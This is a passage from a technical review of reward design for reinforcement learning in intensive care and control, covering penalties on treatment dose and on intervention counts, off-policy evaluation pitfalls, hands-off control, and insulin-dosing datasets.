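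In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) found a similar danger in pain treatment. They used 47,144 intensive care stays to train two policies that dose painkillers and sedatives. One reward penalised only pain. The other also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight. Both policies were associated with lower pain, but the pain-only policy's actions correlated positively with mortality, while the other policy's correlated negatively. These correlations do not prove that the doses caused deaths, but they suggest including the long-term outcome in the reward as an alternative to penalising drug use. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave death out of their reward, because robust patients can survive poor treatment and very sick ones can die despite good treatment.

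### λ as a price

Xu and colleagues show that maximising this reward with a fixed $\lambda$ is the same as maximising the Lagrangian of a problem that limits the expected total treatment cost. $\lambda$ is then the price of treatment, meaning the improvement in health that one more unit has to bring. Suppose an agent can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Health gain | Units of treatment | Net reward, λ = 0.01 | Net reward, λ = 0.05 | Net reward, λ = 0.1 |
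|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.40 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | **0.20** |
| Moderate | 0.55 | 4 | 0.51 | **0.35** | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 0.60 | 8 | **0.52** | 0.20 | −0.20 |

A penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.05$ leads to the moderate policy, and so does a limit of 4 units. However, medR does not set a limit or adjust $\lambda$ to meet one, so the effective limit is the amount of treatment the trained policy uses.

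The treatment penalty also has to suit the length of the stay. When the health terms are added up over $T$ hours, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T, T) - \Phi(s_0, 0)$. The treatment penalties do not cancel, so their total grows with every hour of treatment. In the sample sepsis reward, the patient's measurements make up a third of $\Phi$, so even a complete recovery adds at most 0.33. The vasopressor penalty is 0.25 per hour at the highest level and 0.0625 at the lowest, so two hours at the highest level, or six at the lowest, outweigh a complete recovery. An agent that maximised this reward exactly would therefore give hardly any vasopressor.

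The printed code leaves some variables undefined, so the experiments may have used different scales. But the instructions to the language model make this problem more likely. They include balancing the reward's components, and components that are balanced in a single hour can be far out of balance over three days.

The learning algorithms probably prevented such extreme undertreatment. For sepsis and ventilation, Xu and colleagues used batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions that clinicians take reasonably often in similar states. For dialysis, they used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from actions in the records.

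### Doses, agreement and estimated values

| Treatment | Database | Patients | What the agent chooses | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 7,501 | One of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels | BCQ |
| Ventilation | eICU | 2,168 | One of 18 combinations of airway pressure, oxygen and breath volume | BCQ |
| Dialysis | AmsterdamUMCdb | 857 | A flow rate from 0 to 60 mL per kg per hour | IQL |

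Xu and colleagues compared medR with three common kinds of reward. An outcome reward gives +100 for survival and −100 for death. A process reward scores changes in the patient's condition, such as a change in SOFA score in sepsis. A combined reward uses both. Charts comparing each policy's choices with the clinicians' show that policies trained with these rewards tended to choose higher doses than medR's did. The paper gives no average doses, so the size of the difference is unclear.

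In sepsis, the choice of reward hardly affected how often the policy matched clinicians on vasopressors. Among patients who survived, the match rate was 78.0% with the outcome reward and 78.5% with either the process reward or medR. In the data of Jia and colleagues, clinicians gave no vasopressor 85% of the time, so a policy that never gave any would have matched them more often. For dialysis doses, agreement rose from 56.5% with the combined reward to 66.4% with medR, but agreement varied by about ten percentage points between training runs.

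The estimated values come from weighted importance sampling, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.50 (−55.49, −53.51) | −56.94 (−57.29, −56.59) | −87.61 (−92.51, −82.83) |
| Outcome reward | −45.34 (−46.53, −44.02) | −31.06 (−32.90, −29.20) | −34.95 (−51.31, −17.35) |
| Process reward | −13.12 (−14.03, −12.24) | −24.97 (−26.47, −23.59) | −38.97 (−51.82, −26.13) |
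| Combined reward | −17.73 (−18.93, −16.63) | −24.30 (−25.59, −23.20) | −35.57 (−51.75, −19.90) |
| medR, with GPT-4 | −12.37 (−13.12, −11.63) | −18.96 (−20.77, −17.13) | −34.73 (−52.70, −16.53) |

### Did the charge for treatment cause the gain?

Xu and colleagues present these results as evidence that rewards should include a penalty for treatment, but their own table gives reasons to doubt this. In sepsis, the process reward has no explicit penalty for dose, yet it achieves 98% of medR's gain over clinicians, and the two intervals overlap. SOFA may still penalise treatment implicitly, because it counts vasopressor use as a sign of failing circulation. Dialysis is a clearer comparison, because the outcome reward there has no explicit or implicit penalty for treatment and does as well as medR.

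Ventilation is the only task in which medR clearly beats all three common rewards. Even there, a reward in which a language model scored each patient's treatment directly, without a dose formula, came close to medR (−20.72, with an overlapping interval).

The scoring could also favour light treatment. All the values above use a separate evaluation reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. The paper does not give the reward's formula, but if it subtracts dose, as medR's instructions require, a policy that treats less scores higher whether or not its patients do better.

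One of the measures for choosing among 20 candidate rewards calculates the hourly improvement in health minus 0.1 times the dose, then checks how closely each candidate correlates with the result. This favours rewards that also subtract dose, so medR's top score on this measure in all three tasks is weak evidence for penalising dose.

In the relevant ablation test, Xu and colleagues removed the reward's design for health, data freshness and treatment cost all at once. They reported only the measures used to choose a reward, not doses or estimated values. Without the three parts, the correlation with the dose-adjusted measure fell from 0.69 to 0.56 in sepsis, and by only 0.02 in each of the other tasks. They prove in the appendix that, among policies that reach the same health score in the same time, the reward favours the one with the lowest treatment cost. This follows from the formula for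 any positive $\lambda$ and does not show that patients benefit. No experiment removes the dose charge alone or varies $\lambda$. A direct test would be to retrain the policies with several values of $\lambda$, including zero, and compare them using a reward that ignores dose.

Even such a test would need a more reliable evaluation. The sepsis policies match clinicians on both drugs in only about 27% of hours, so the estimates must depend on softened policies and very unequal weights. Xu and colleagues do not report an effective sample size. Their narrow intervals are weak evidence that the estimates are reliable, because resampling the same patients adds no information about outcomes those patients never had.

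The comparison with clinicians may also be unfair, because the learned policies are evaluated with weights that favour patients with short stays, while the clinicians' value is calculated without weights. If the evaluation reward is negative in most hours, as a total of −54.50 suggests, short stays score better because they have fewer such hours. This could help explain why every learned policy scores better than the clinicians, including those trained on survival alone.

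Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, show how much hourly steps weaken this kind of estimate. They softened their policies and capped extreme weights. The effective sample size was 306 out of roughly 2,750 test patients with eight-hour steps, but only 48 with hourly steps. The same proportion of medR's roughly 750 test patients would give an effective sample size of 13.

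### Low doses without a charge

Sun and Tang's results show that policies can favour low doses even when the reward doesn't penalise treatment. Their reward is +100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. They trained sepsis policies with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using two versions of BCQ. Almost all of the policies chose no vasopressor and little fluid most often.

The data and the algorithm can produce this pattern without any penalty. Clinicians give no vasopressor most of the time, and BCQ removes doses that are rare in a given state. Sun and Tang also required a minimum effective sample size when selecting their final policies, which favours policies that make common choices. The agents may also have learned to undertreat the sickest patients, as Gottesman and colleagues' agents did. Imitation cannot fully explain the pattern, because the policies' doses still differed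 substantially from the clinicians'.

These policies did not clearly outperform clinicians either. With four-hour steps, the more stable version had an estimated value of 94.9 (interval 92.5 to 96.7), compared with 94.1 for the clinicians.

A low dose from medR therefore does not by itself show that its penalty on the amount of treatment worked. The comparison between rewards is better evidence, because Xu and colleagues used the same algorithm within each task and still saw lower doses with medR. But medR differs from the other rewards in several ways, any of which could have lowered the dose.

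### Charging twice for the same drug

Designers can also charge for a drug without noticing, if the health score already includes it. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built simulated patients from hospital records so that agents can practise on them. The reward in their sepsis simulator is

$$b = -\text{SOFA} - \lambda_v \times \text{vasopressor dose}$$

The SOFA score used here rises when the vasopressor dose passes 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If each threshold adds one point, a dose of 0.12 raises the SOFA penalty by three points, and the second term penalises the same dose again. Above 0.25 the SOFA penalty stops rising, so only the second term discourages an increase from 0.3 to 1. The second term therefore has some purpose at high doses, but at low doses it mostly repeats the SOFA penalty.

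The larger difficulty is that an agent optimising the SOFA score can improve it by withholding vasopressors, without improving the patient's circulation. Doctors use the score to describe how ill a patient is, and the need for a vasopressor counts as a sign of failing circulation. The harm from withholding the drug would barely show in the simulator, because its description of a sepsis patient leaves out blood pressure. In its hand-written equations, vasopressors raise lactate, reduce urine output and bring no benefit. A neural network fitted to each patient's record corrects these equations and may restore some of the benefit.

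Wang and colleagues also use SOFA to judge the finished policies. With fixed intervals between decisions, policies tailored to individual patients ended with an average score of 5.6, while a single policy for everyone ended with 7.3. The 1.7-point difference could come from better organ function or from less vasopressor. Reporting the score without its vasopressor part would help separate these explanations. The same concern applies to medR, whose sepsis health score includes SOFA alongside an explicit penalty for dose.

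Wang and colleagues avoid the double charge in a second simulator, for patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The reward includes mean arterial pressure, with a full point between 65 and 80 mmHg and less on either side. The vasopressor penalty is 0.8 times the square of the dose, where the dose is a fraction of the maximum. Raising the pressure from 55 to 65 gains 0.64 points per hour. Half the maximum dose, with a penalty of 0.2, is worth giving for that gain, but the full dose, with a penalty of 0.8, is not. If the pressure starts at 50, the gain is 1.44 and the full dose is worthwhile. The penalty discourages needless treatment but still allows a rescue because the reward also includes the drug's benefit.

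### Which penalties can the records compare?

To choose between two values of $\lambda$, a designer has to know how patients would do under the policy that each one produces. Patient records often lack this information, because a penalty on dose can push the agent towards treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, studied this problem in ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark that Zhang and Mi used. Only 2,238 of its 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment appear more than 20 times in the underlying records. For the rest, the benchmark has to use invented outcomes. By default, it gives a rare treatment the average outcome of the common treatments in that state.

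This default can make a dose penalty look harmless. Suppose that patients in severe shock nearly always receive a high or very high dose, and that 60% survive on either. The benchmark then also assigns a 60% survival rate to withholding vasopressors. Even a tiny dose penalty makes withholding them the best choice, and the estimated survival does not fall.

An alternative setting assumes that every rare treatment leads to death. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0% under the default setting, close to the 78.4% that Zhang and Mi reported for their trained policy. Under the alternative, the random policy's survival rate falls to 0.8%, and the clinicians' falls from 78.2% to 41.6% because they sometimes use rare treatments too.

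Alif and colleagues therefore calculate a range of possible values for each policy and rank two policies only if their ranges do not overlap. They generated policies with 20 learning methods and looked at the pairs in which at least one policy might use a rare treatment. Without further assumptions, they could rank only 6.6% of these pairs. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than the usual ones raised the share to 46.3%. However, a designer who penalises treatment may hope that unusually light treatment is better than usual care, and this assumption can rule that out in advance.

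A designer can avoid this problem by using a mask to restrict policies to common treatments. The rankings of these policies can still be wrong, because the records also give imprecise estimates for common treatments. Alif and colleagues used simulators in which they knew the true outcomes. When they estimated treatment effects from data, about one in ten of the rankings they had accepted was wrong, and most of the errors were in comparisons between policies that used only common treatments.

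## Putting a price or a limit on the number of interventions

A penalty on the total dose is the same whether the dose is given in one intervention or many. If each intervention takes a nurse's time, wears out a part or draws on a limited supply, designers can penalise each intervention or limit how many are allowed.

*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to state such a problem. A designer can maximise performance with at most $B$ non-zero actions, or minimise the number of non-zero actions needed to achieve the control goal. A third option is to combine performance and the number of actions in one objective, which amounts to a penalty on each non-zero action. There are usually too many combinations to search for an exact solution, so engineers mostly replace the count with something easier to minimise, such as the total absolute effort.

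### Resting for as long as possible

One branch of control theory studies how long a controller can do nothing and still finish its task. Examples include a train that coasts between stations and a car that shuts off its engine at a red light. Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014), in *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, stated this as a general problem. A system starts in a known state and must reach a target state at a fixed time $T$. The command $u(t)$ can take any value between −1 and 1, and $\lVert u \rVert_0$ is the total time for which it is non-zero. The maximum hands-off control is the command that reaches the target with the smallest $\lVert u \rVert_0$.

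The limit on the size of the command is essential. Suppose $u$ is the speed of an object that has to move 3 units. At a top speed of 1, it must move for at least 3 units of time. Without a top speed, it could move at 30 for 0.1 units of time, at 300 for 0.01, or faster still for even less time. Penalising only the time spent acting therefore encourages the largest command available.

Active time is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a command changes from zero to something tiny. Total absolute effort, $\int |u|\,dt$, is much easier, and Nagahara and colleagues prove that it often gives the same answer. The command never exceeds 1 in size, so the total effort of any control is at most its active time. The two are equal if the command only takes the values −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the control with the least effort, $u_1$, is of this kind. Then for any other control $u$ that reaches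 the target,

$$\lVert u_1 \rVert_0 = \int |u_1|\,dt \le \int |u|\,dt \le \lVert u \rVert_0$$

so no other control rests for longer.

The least-effort control is usually of this kind, because an absolute penalty tends to leave the command either off or at full strength, as it did for the robot's motor. The exception is a tie, when the benefit of an extra unit of command exactly equals its penalty, so every command from zero to the maximum is equally good. Control theorists call the problem normal if ties occur only at isolated instants. The control then switches between full strength and off, a pattern they call "bang-off-bang".

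Active time is also different from the number of interventions. One three-hour infusion and thirty six-minute infusions have the same active time, but the thirty take far more work. Nagahara and colleagues show that the number of switches has an upper limit for a class of linear systems, but their method does not minimise that number.

Sudden switching can be unacceptable in machines that cannot change their output abruptly. *Maximum-Hands-Off Control and L^1 Optimality* (Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić, 2013), an earlier version of the work, adds a squared penalty to the absolute one. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the squared term is $\tfrac12 u^2$, the command stays at zero until an extra unit of command is worth 1, then rises gradually and reaches full strength when an extra unit is worth 2. The command no longer jumps, but the controller spends more time acting.

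### When the least effort gives no rest

*Characterization of Maximum Hands-Off Control* (Chatterjee, Nagahara and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which the shortcut fails. The case is like that of a vehicle 10 units from its target and approaching at a speed of 3. The command sets the vehicle's acceleration, and the vehicle must stop at the target within 5 units of time.

The speed must fall by 3, so the total effort is at least 3 no matter when the vehicle brakes. The vehicle can coast for 11/6 time units, brake at full strength for 3, and rest at the target for the last 1/6. It can also brake at a strength of 0.2 for the first 2.5 time units and at full strength for the other 2.5. Both controls stop the vehicle in the right place with a total effort of 3, so an absolute penalty scores them equally, even though the second is never zero. When Chatterjee and colleagues minimised the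 effort numerically, the solver returned a control that was not sparse.

The failure matters for reinforcement learning because designers often use an absolute penalty hoping to make actions rare. If early, gentle intervention works as well per unit as late, strong intervention, this penalty gives the agent no incentive to act less often, whereas a fixed penalty for each intervention does.

### Learning when to act

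The hands-off methods above need a model of the system. *Timing Is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns by trial and error in problems where each action has a cost. The algorithm, LICRA (Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm), trains two policies. One proposes an action, such as how hard to brake, and the other decides at every step whether to carry out the proposal or take the default action.

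Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, let $R$ be the reward before that cost, and write 0 for the default action. If $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$, the best achievable value is

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{ \max_{a \ne 0}\big[R(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(s_a)\big],\;\; R(s,0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(s_0) \Big\}$$

The first term is the value of acting now and the second is the value of waiting. With a fixed cost $\kappa$ for every action, the agent should act only if

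$$\max_{a \ne 0}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(s_a)\big] - \big[R(s,0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(s_0)\big] > \kappa$$

The left side is the gain from acting now instead of waiting one step. It replaces the one-step threshold from the dosing example and already includes the chance to act later. Suppose a fault will cause a loss of 5 unless it is repaired or clears up by itself, and a repair costs 1. The fault has an even chance of clearing up in the next step. If it doesn't, the agent can still repair it, with an extra loss of 0.2 for the delay. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6, which is also the gain from repairing now. This is less than the repair cost of 1, so the agent waits, even though repairing now could prevent a loss of 5.

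The rule divides the states into those where the agent acts and those where it waits. Designers can also set this division by hand, as with the power grid agents described in a later section, which act only when the grid is in danger. In LICRA, the agent learns the division, and the policy that chooses actions trains only on the steps where the agent acted.

Mguni and colleagues compared LICRA with standard algorithms that faced the same costs and could also choose to do nothing. One version of LICRA used PPO for both policies, and the other used SAC to decide when to act. The table gives average final returns.

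| Task | Cost of acting | LICRA with PPO | PPO | LICRA with SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between two assets | 1 per trade | 26.40 | 19.60 | – | – |
| Driving in traffic | Fixed cost plus the square of the acceleration | 2.63 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 0.37 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 5 per action | 58.84 | 49.77 | 98.03 | 61.20 |

The largest relative gain is in driving, because the standard agents there draw their acceleration from a continuous range. They almost never draw exactly zero, so they incur the fixed penalty at nearly every step. Adding a separate decision to do nothing removes this problem. The relative gain is smaller in the other two tasks, where doing nothing is already one option in a short list.

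All the agents faced the same price, so these comparisons test the split into two policies. In the landing task, LICRA with SAC also learned fastest and scored highest when actions had no cost. The returns also don't show how often each agent acted. A test on a single-lane road shows the effect of the price more clearly. The car slowed down unless the agent accelerated, and driving too slowly incurred a different penalty in each of three zones. As Mguni and colleagues raised the fixed cost of accelerating, the agent increasingly saved its interventions for the zone with the highest penalty.

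They also varied the length of the marked stretch in which the agent had to stop a car, on a lane 500 units long. LICRA's advantage over PPO was largest when the stretch was 50 units long and shrank as the stretch grew, though some advantage remained when it covered the whole lane.

### Adding a budget to the state

Some limits are absolute, such as five rounds of ammunition or a tank of fuel. Mguni and colleagues handle these by adding the number of remaining interventions, $z$, to the state. The value of $z$ starts at the limit $n$ and falls by one whenever the agent intervenes. If it drops below zero, the agent receives a large negative reward. A designer could also mask every action except the default once $z$ reaches zero, which would enforce the limit during training as well.

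With $z$ in the state, the agent can be generous with its first intervention and careful with its last. The rule for acting changes accordingly. Apart from any direct cost, the gain from acting now must exceed

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_a, z) - V(s_a, z-1)\big]$$

which is the future value of the intervention that the agent uses up. A budget therefore works like a price that depends on the situation. It is high when few interventions remain and trouble is likely, and zero when the agent has more than it could use.

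In the budget experiment, a car had limited fuel, and each acceleration or braking used fuel in proportion to its strength. Most of the standard algorithms learned nothing, probably because they used up the fuel while exploring at random. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that trains an agent within a limit on expected cost, matched LICRA in some training runs but was slower and less consistent.

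### Making scarce actions less likely

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2021) address this exploration problem in *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization*. In their setting, an agent can take at least one of its actions no more than $K$ times per episode, such as firing a gun with five bullets. An agent that explores by trying all actions equally often uses up its bullets before a target appears, so it rarely experiences a good shot.

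Their algorithm, ASRE (Action Sparsity Regularization), does not know in advance which actions are scarce. It makes one action rare for several episodes and records the average reward $\mu(a)$. A high reward suggests that the agent does better when it uses the action sparingly. The algorithm turns these scores into a baseline probability for each action, $p(a) \propto \exp(-\mu(a))$, and penalises the policy for departing from this baseline. The best policy is then

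$$\pi(a|s) \propto p(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is also a form of price, because moving $p(a)$ inside the exponential is equivalent to subtracting $-\lambda \ln p(a)$ from the value of each action. Suppose an agent can fire or wait, with baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Firing then has a price of 0.023 and waiting a price of 0.001. If the two actions have equal values, the agent fires 10% of the time. It fires half the time if firing is worth 0.022 more than waiting, and 94% of the time if it is worth 0.05 more. The agent's interventions can be sparse in time, but its policy never rules out an action completely.

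Pang and colleagues tested ASRE on stock trading, a shooting game with five bullets, and a simulated football attack. It outperformed the standard algorithms in the first two tasks, while PPO came close in football. During training on stocks, ASRE traded at fewer than 10% of steps, compared with more than 60% for SAC and a deep Q-network (DQN). The weight $\lambda$ needed care:

| $\lambda$ | Stock trading | Shooting | Football |
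|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4.28 | 3.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.72 | 4.41 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 2.75 | 2.46 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.46 | −0.84 |

A large $\lambda$ ties the policy to baseline probabilities that are the same in every state, so the agent cannot respond to a good opportunity.

The researchers also gave DQN a fixed penalty of 0.1 for each use of a scarce action. DQN scored poorly on all three tasks, and they conclude that simply adding a negative reward is not effective. The evidence for this is thin because they tested only one penalty size with one algorithm. LICRA's results show that agents can learn with a fixed penalty per action, so the problem may have been DQN's exploration.

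ASRE is also poorly suited to encouraging inaction. As expected, it gave a low baseline probability to firing in the shooting game and to shooting in football, but it also gave a low one to doing nothing in both games. It discourages any action that seems to lower the score when used often, which in some tasks includes the default action.

### Choosing a treatment and how long to keep it

In medicine, a clinician's attention is often the scarce resource. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* limits the number of times anyone reassesses the patient to at most $K$ over the whole stay. At each interaction, the agent chooses a treatment rule and how long to keep it. Treatment continues under that rule until the next interaction, so the limit applies to decisions and not to the amount of drug. The state includes the time and the number of interactions so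 far, which serves the same purpose as $z$ in LICRA.

The danger is that a patient who is safe at one interaction becomes unsafe before the next. The method therefore requires the patient to stay within safe limits at every moment of the stay with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Nobody can check every moment in advance, so the method uses a stricter check at the start of each interval. Let $g(x)$ measure how far the patient's state $x$ is beyond the safe limit, so that negative values are safe. For an interval of length $\delta$, the agent can proceed only if

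$$g(x) + L\left(\frac{e^{\rho\delta}-1}{\rho}\,b + \sigma e^{\rho\delta}\,W\right) \le 0$$

The term in brackets is the furthest the patient's state could move during the interval. It depends on the initial drift $b$, the rate $\rho$ at which a deviation compounds, the patient's sensitivity $\sigma$ to random disturbances, and a bound $W$ on those disturbances. $L$ converts this movement into the largest possible change in $g$.

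The experiments use blood lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, with a safe limit of 8.5 mmol/L. As an invented example, let $b$ be 0.5 per hour, $\rho$ be 0.1 per hour, and $L$, $\sigma$ and $W$ all be 1. For a patient with a lactate of 5, the margin is 3.5 and the check allows an interval of about three and a half hours. At a lactate of 7, it allows about 48 minutes. At 7.5, the possible disturbance alone uses up the margin, so no interval passes the check. Sicker patients need earlier reassessment, which a fixed timetable cannot provide.

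The risk also accumulates over the stay. In each interval, the check may fail or the disturbances may exceed $W$. If each of these two failures has a probability of at most $\alpha/(2K)$, the total risk over $K$ intervals is at most $\alpha$. For a total risk of 5% and eight interactions, each failure can have a probability of at most about 0.3% per interval.

The main experiment simulates one sepsis patient for 96 hours, with interactions between half an hour and 36 hours apart. It compares agents that choose when to interact with agents that follow an evenly spaced schedule, which for eight interactions means every 12 hours. CPO and the related PCPO train with the safety constraint, while SAC and TRPO train without it. A run counts as safe if lactate stays below 8.5 from hour 20 on.

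| Algorithm | Safe runs, chosen times | Safe runs, even spacing | Average SOFA, chosen times | Average SOFA, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 100% | 0.6% | 7.85 | 8.15 |
| PCPO | 99.6% | 4.6% | 7.92 | 8.06 |
| SAC | 25.8% | 0% | 8.92 | 8.25 |
| TRPO | 3.2% | 0.2% | 8.59 | 8.08 |

Flexible timing reliably kept the patient safe only when combined with the safety constraint. Without the constraint, it worsened organ failure (SOFA) scores, while the two together improved them modestly, by 0.3 points or less.

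The difference between 100% and 0.6% overstates the benefit, because average lactate was 8.53 under CPO's even schedule, just above the limit of 8.5, and 6.23 with chosen times. With twelve interactions, average lactate fell below the limit under both schedules. The limit is lenient, since doctors consider levels above 2 abnormal and associate levels above 4 with significantly higher mortality. In a second simulator, built from groups of similar patients, every method met the 8.5 limit, so the researchers lowered it to 3.5.

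The experiments also did not use the check described above. A margin that depended on the interval's length made training unstable, so the researchers used a constant one, for instance by training the agent to keep lactate below 3.5 or 2.8. The 100% figure is therefore evidence for combining a large safety margin with flexible timing, but is only weak evidence about the formula. Results also changed with the constraint's cost limit. With ten interactions, CPO with chosen times was almost perfectly safe at some limits and much less safe at others. The researchers trained only one policy per method, so it is unclear whether a second training run would give similar results.

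### When an early emergency uses up the budget

A price and a limit can lead to the same average number of interventions but very different treatment for individual patients. Suppose a patient has an early emergency in which three interventions are each worth 10 points of health, and a 30% chance of a later crisis in which one intervention is worth 20. One agent is penalised 4 points per intervention, and another is limited to three interventions.

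The agent with the price acts whenever the benefit exceeds 4, so it treats both crises. The agent with the budget has one intervention left after two early ones. Using it now is worth 10, while saving it for the second crisis has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The agent therefore uses it now, which is the right decision under its rules, but 30% of these patients then reach the second crisis with no treatment left.

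| Patient | Price of 4: interventions | Price of 4: health gained | Budget of 3: interventions | Budget of 3: health gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crises | 4 | 50 | 3 | 30 |
| Early emergency only | 3 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| No crisis, several minor problems worth 1 each | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows the opposite fault, in which the agent with the budget treats minor problems because unused interventions have no further value once the danger of a crisis has passed. Raising the budget to four would save the patient with two crises but allow a fourth minor treatment for the patient with none. Keeping the budget and adding a small price per intervention would stop the minor treatments, but it would not help a patient whose budget has run out.

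The same problem can arise in the sepsis simulation. With eight interactions in 96 hours and at most 36 hours between them, an agent that uses six in the first 10 hours has two left, which cover at most another 72 hours and end the schedule at hour 82. To reach hour 96, the agent has to stop at five early interactions and then leave an average of almost 29 hours between reassessments, even if the patient is still unstable. If the safety check only allows intervals of up to three and a half hours, eight interactions cover at most 28 hours, and no policy can satisfy both the check and the budget.

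A price, however, does not cap the workload. A patient with twenty serious problems gets twenty interventions, and on a busy ward there may be nobody to carry them out. A budget is necessary when the supply is finite, as with fuel or ammunition. When the limit only expresses a preference for fewer interventions, it seems safer to use a price, like the one for alerts in ACAS X, and to call in a clinician when the count is high instead of blocking further treatment.

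## Keeping the current insulin dose as an explicit choice

In most of the previous examples, the agent delivered nothing unless it acted, but an insulin infusion continues at its current rate when the agent does nothing.

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, many people with type 2 diabetes need extra, and severe illness can raise glucose even in patients without diabetes. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. High glucose mostly causes damage slowly, but very low glucose deprives the brain of fuel and can kill within hours. The diabetes simulator built for testing agents in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) therefore penalises low glucose more than high glucose.

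Insulin also acts with a delay. In one of the simulated patients that Tian and colleagues use, extra insulin in the blood halves every 3.5 minutes, but its effect on glucose halves only every 139 minutes. Suppose an agent gives insulin, finds glucose still high ten minutes later and gives more. Most of the first dose's effect is still to come, so the two doses add up, which doctors call insulin stacking, and glucose can fall too far.

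Leaving the dose unchanged and waiting is therefore often right. A policy that picks a rate from a continuous scale will almost never pick exactly the current one, just as the driving agents in the previous section almost never chose exactly zero acceleration. Adding a change penalty to the training loss makes the changes smaller, but designers can also include "keep the current rate" among the available actions.

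### Separate choices to keep, stop or change

Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, do this for intensive care. Their dataset covers 12,209 patients on insulin infusions and 376,310 decisions, from the MIMIC-IV records of a single US hospital. Hospital records list rate changes but not decisions to keep the rate the same, so they had to infer those decisions. They assume that clinicians make a dosing decision whenever they measure glucose, and look at what happened to the rate from 5 minutes before the measurement until 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next one.

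The policy network first selects whether to keep the rate, stop the infusion or change the rate. For a change, it then selects one of 14 sizes: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units per hour, up or down. Clinicians mostly change the rate in round steps, so replacing each real change with the nearest size on the list gives an average error of only 0.017 units per hour. Frost and Harris had already dropped changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers.

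Making "keep the current rate" a separate choice also avoids averaging clinicians' different decisions. Suppose that in some state half the clinicians keep the rate and half raise it by 2. A network trained to predict a single number with the smallest squared error will output a rise of 1, which none of them chose. A network with separate choices can give each option a probability of one half.

As a baseline, the researchers trained a network to imitate the clinicians. The table gives its accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher score to a random case where clinicians took the action than to a random case where they did not. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

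| Action | Definition (units per hour) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rate | Change of less than 0.25 | 0.824 |
| Stop the infusion | From above 0.1 to below 0.1 | 0.942 |
| Lower the rate | Decrease of more than 0.25 | 0.912 |
| Raise the rate | Increase of more than 0.25 | 0.897 |

The network's predicted doses were off by 0.61 units per hour on average. Keeping the rate was the hardest action to predict, which does not fit well with the idea that inaction makes behaviour predictable. Frost and Harris suggest that this is because clinicians differ more over when to do nothing. Labelling may also contribute, since the dataset records a decision to keep the rate even if a busy nurse raises it 40 minutes after a high reading.

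Clinicians measure glucose at widely varying intervals. The average episode has 28 decisions in 42 hours, or one every hour and a half. With a fixed discount factor of 0.95 per decision, a reward at the next measurement counts for 95% of its value whether that measurement is ten minutes or four hours away. Frost and Harris also tried a factor of 0.999 per minute, which gives 99% after ten minutes and 79% after four hours.

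Frost and Harris trained policies with both versions, using implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. All four policies had higher estimated returns than the clinicians, and implicit Q-learning with per-minute discounting did best. The estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation, which can be inaccurate for actions that are rare in the records. The reward depends only on the next glucose reading and includes no penalty for changing the rate, so the policies can easily keep the current dose, but the reward does not specifically favour doing so. Frost and Harris do not report how often each policy kept the rate.

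### What fixed time steps do to an unchanged dose

Most medical studies avoid irregular gaps by averaging the records over fixed time steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 used data resampled in this way.

Averaging the infusion rate over each time step can misrepresent whether the dose changed. Suppose a nurse raises the rate once, from 2 to 4 units per hour, halfway through a four-hour step. The averages for the steps before, during and after the change are 2, 3 and 4, so the data show two changes and a rate of 3 that nobody set. Now suppose an infusion running at 2 stops for an hour, runs at 4 for the next hour to catch up, and then returns to 2 for two hours. The average is still 2, so the data show an unchanged dose.

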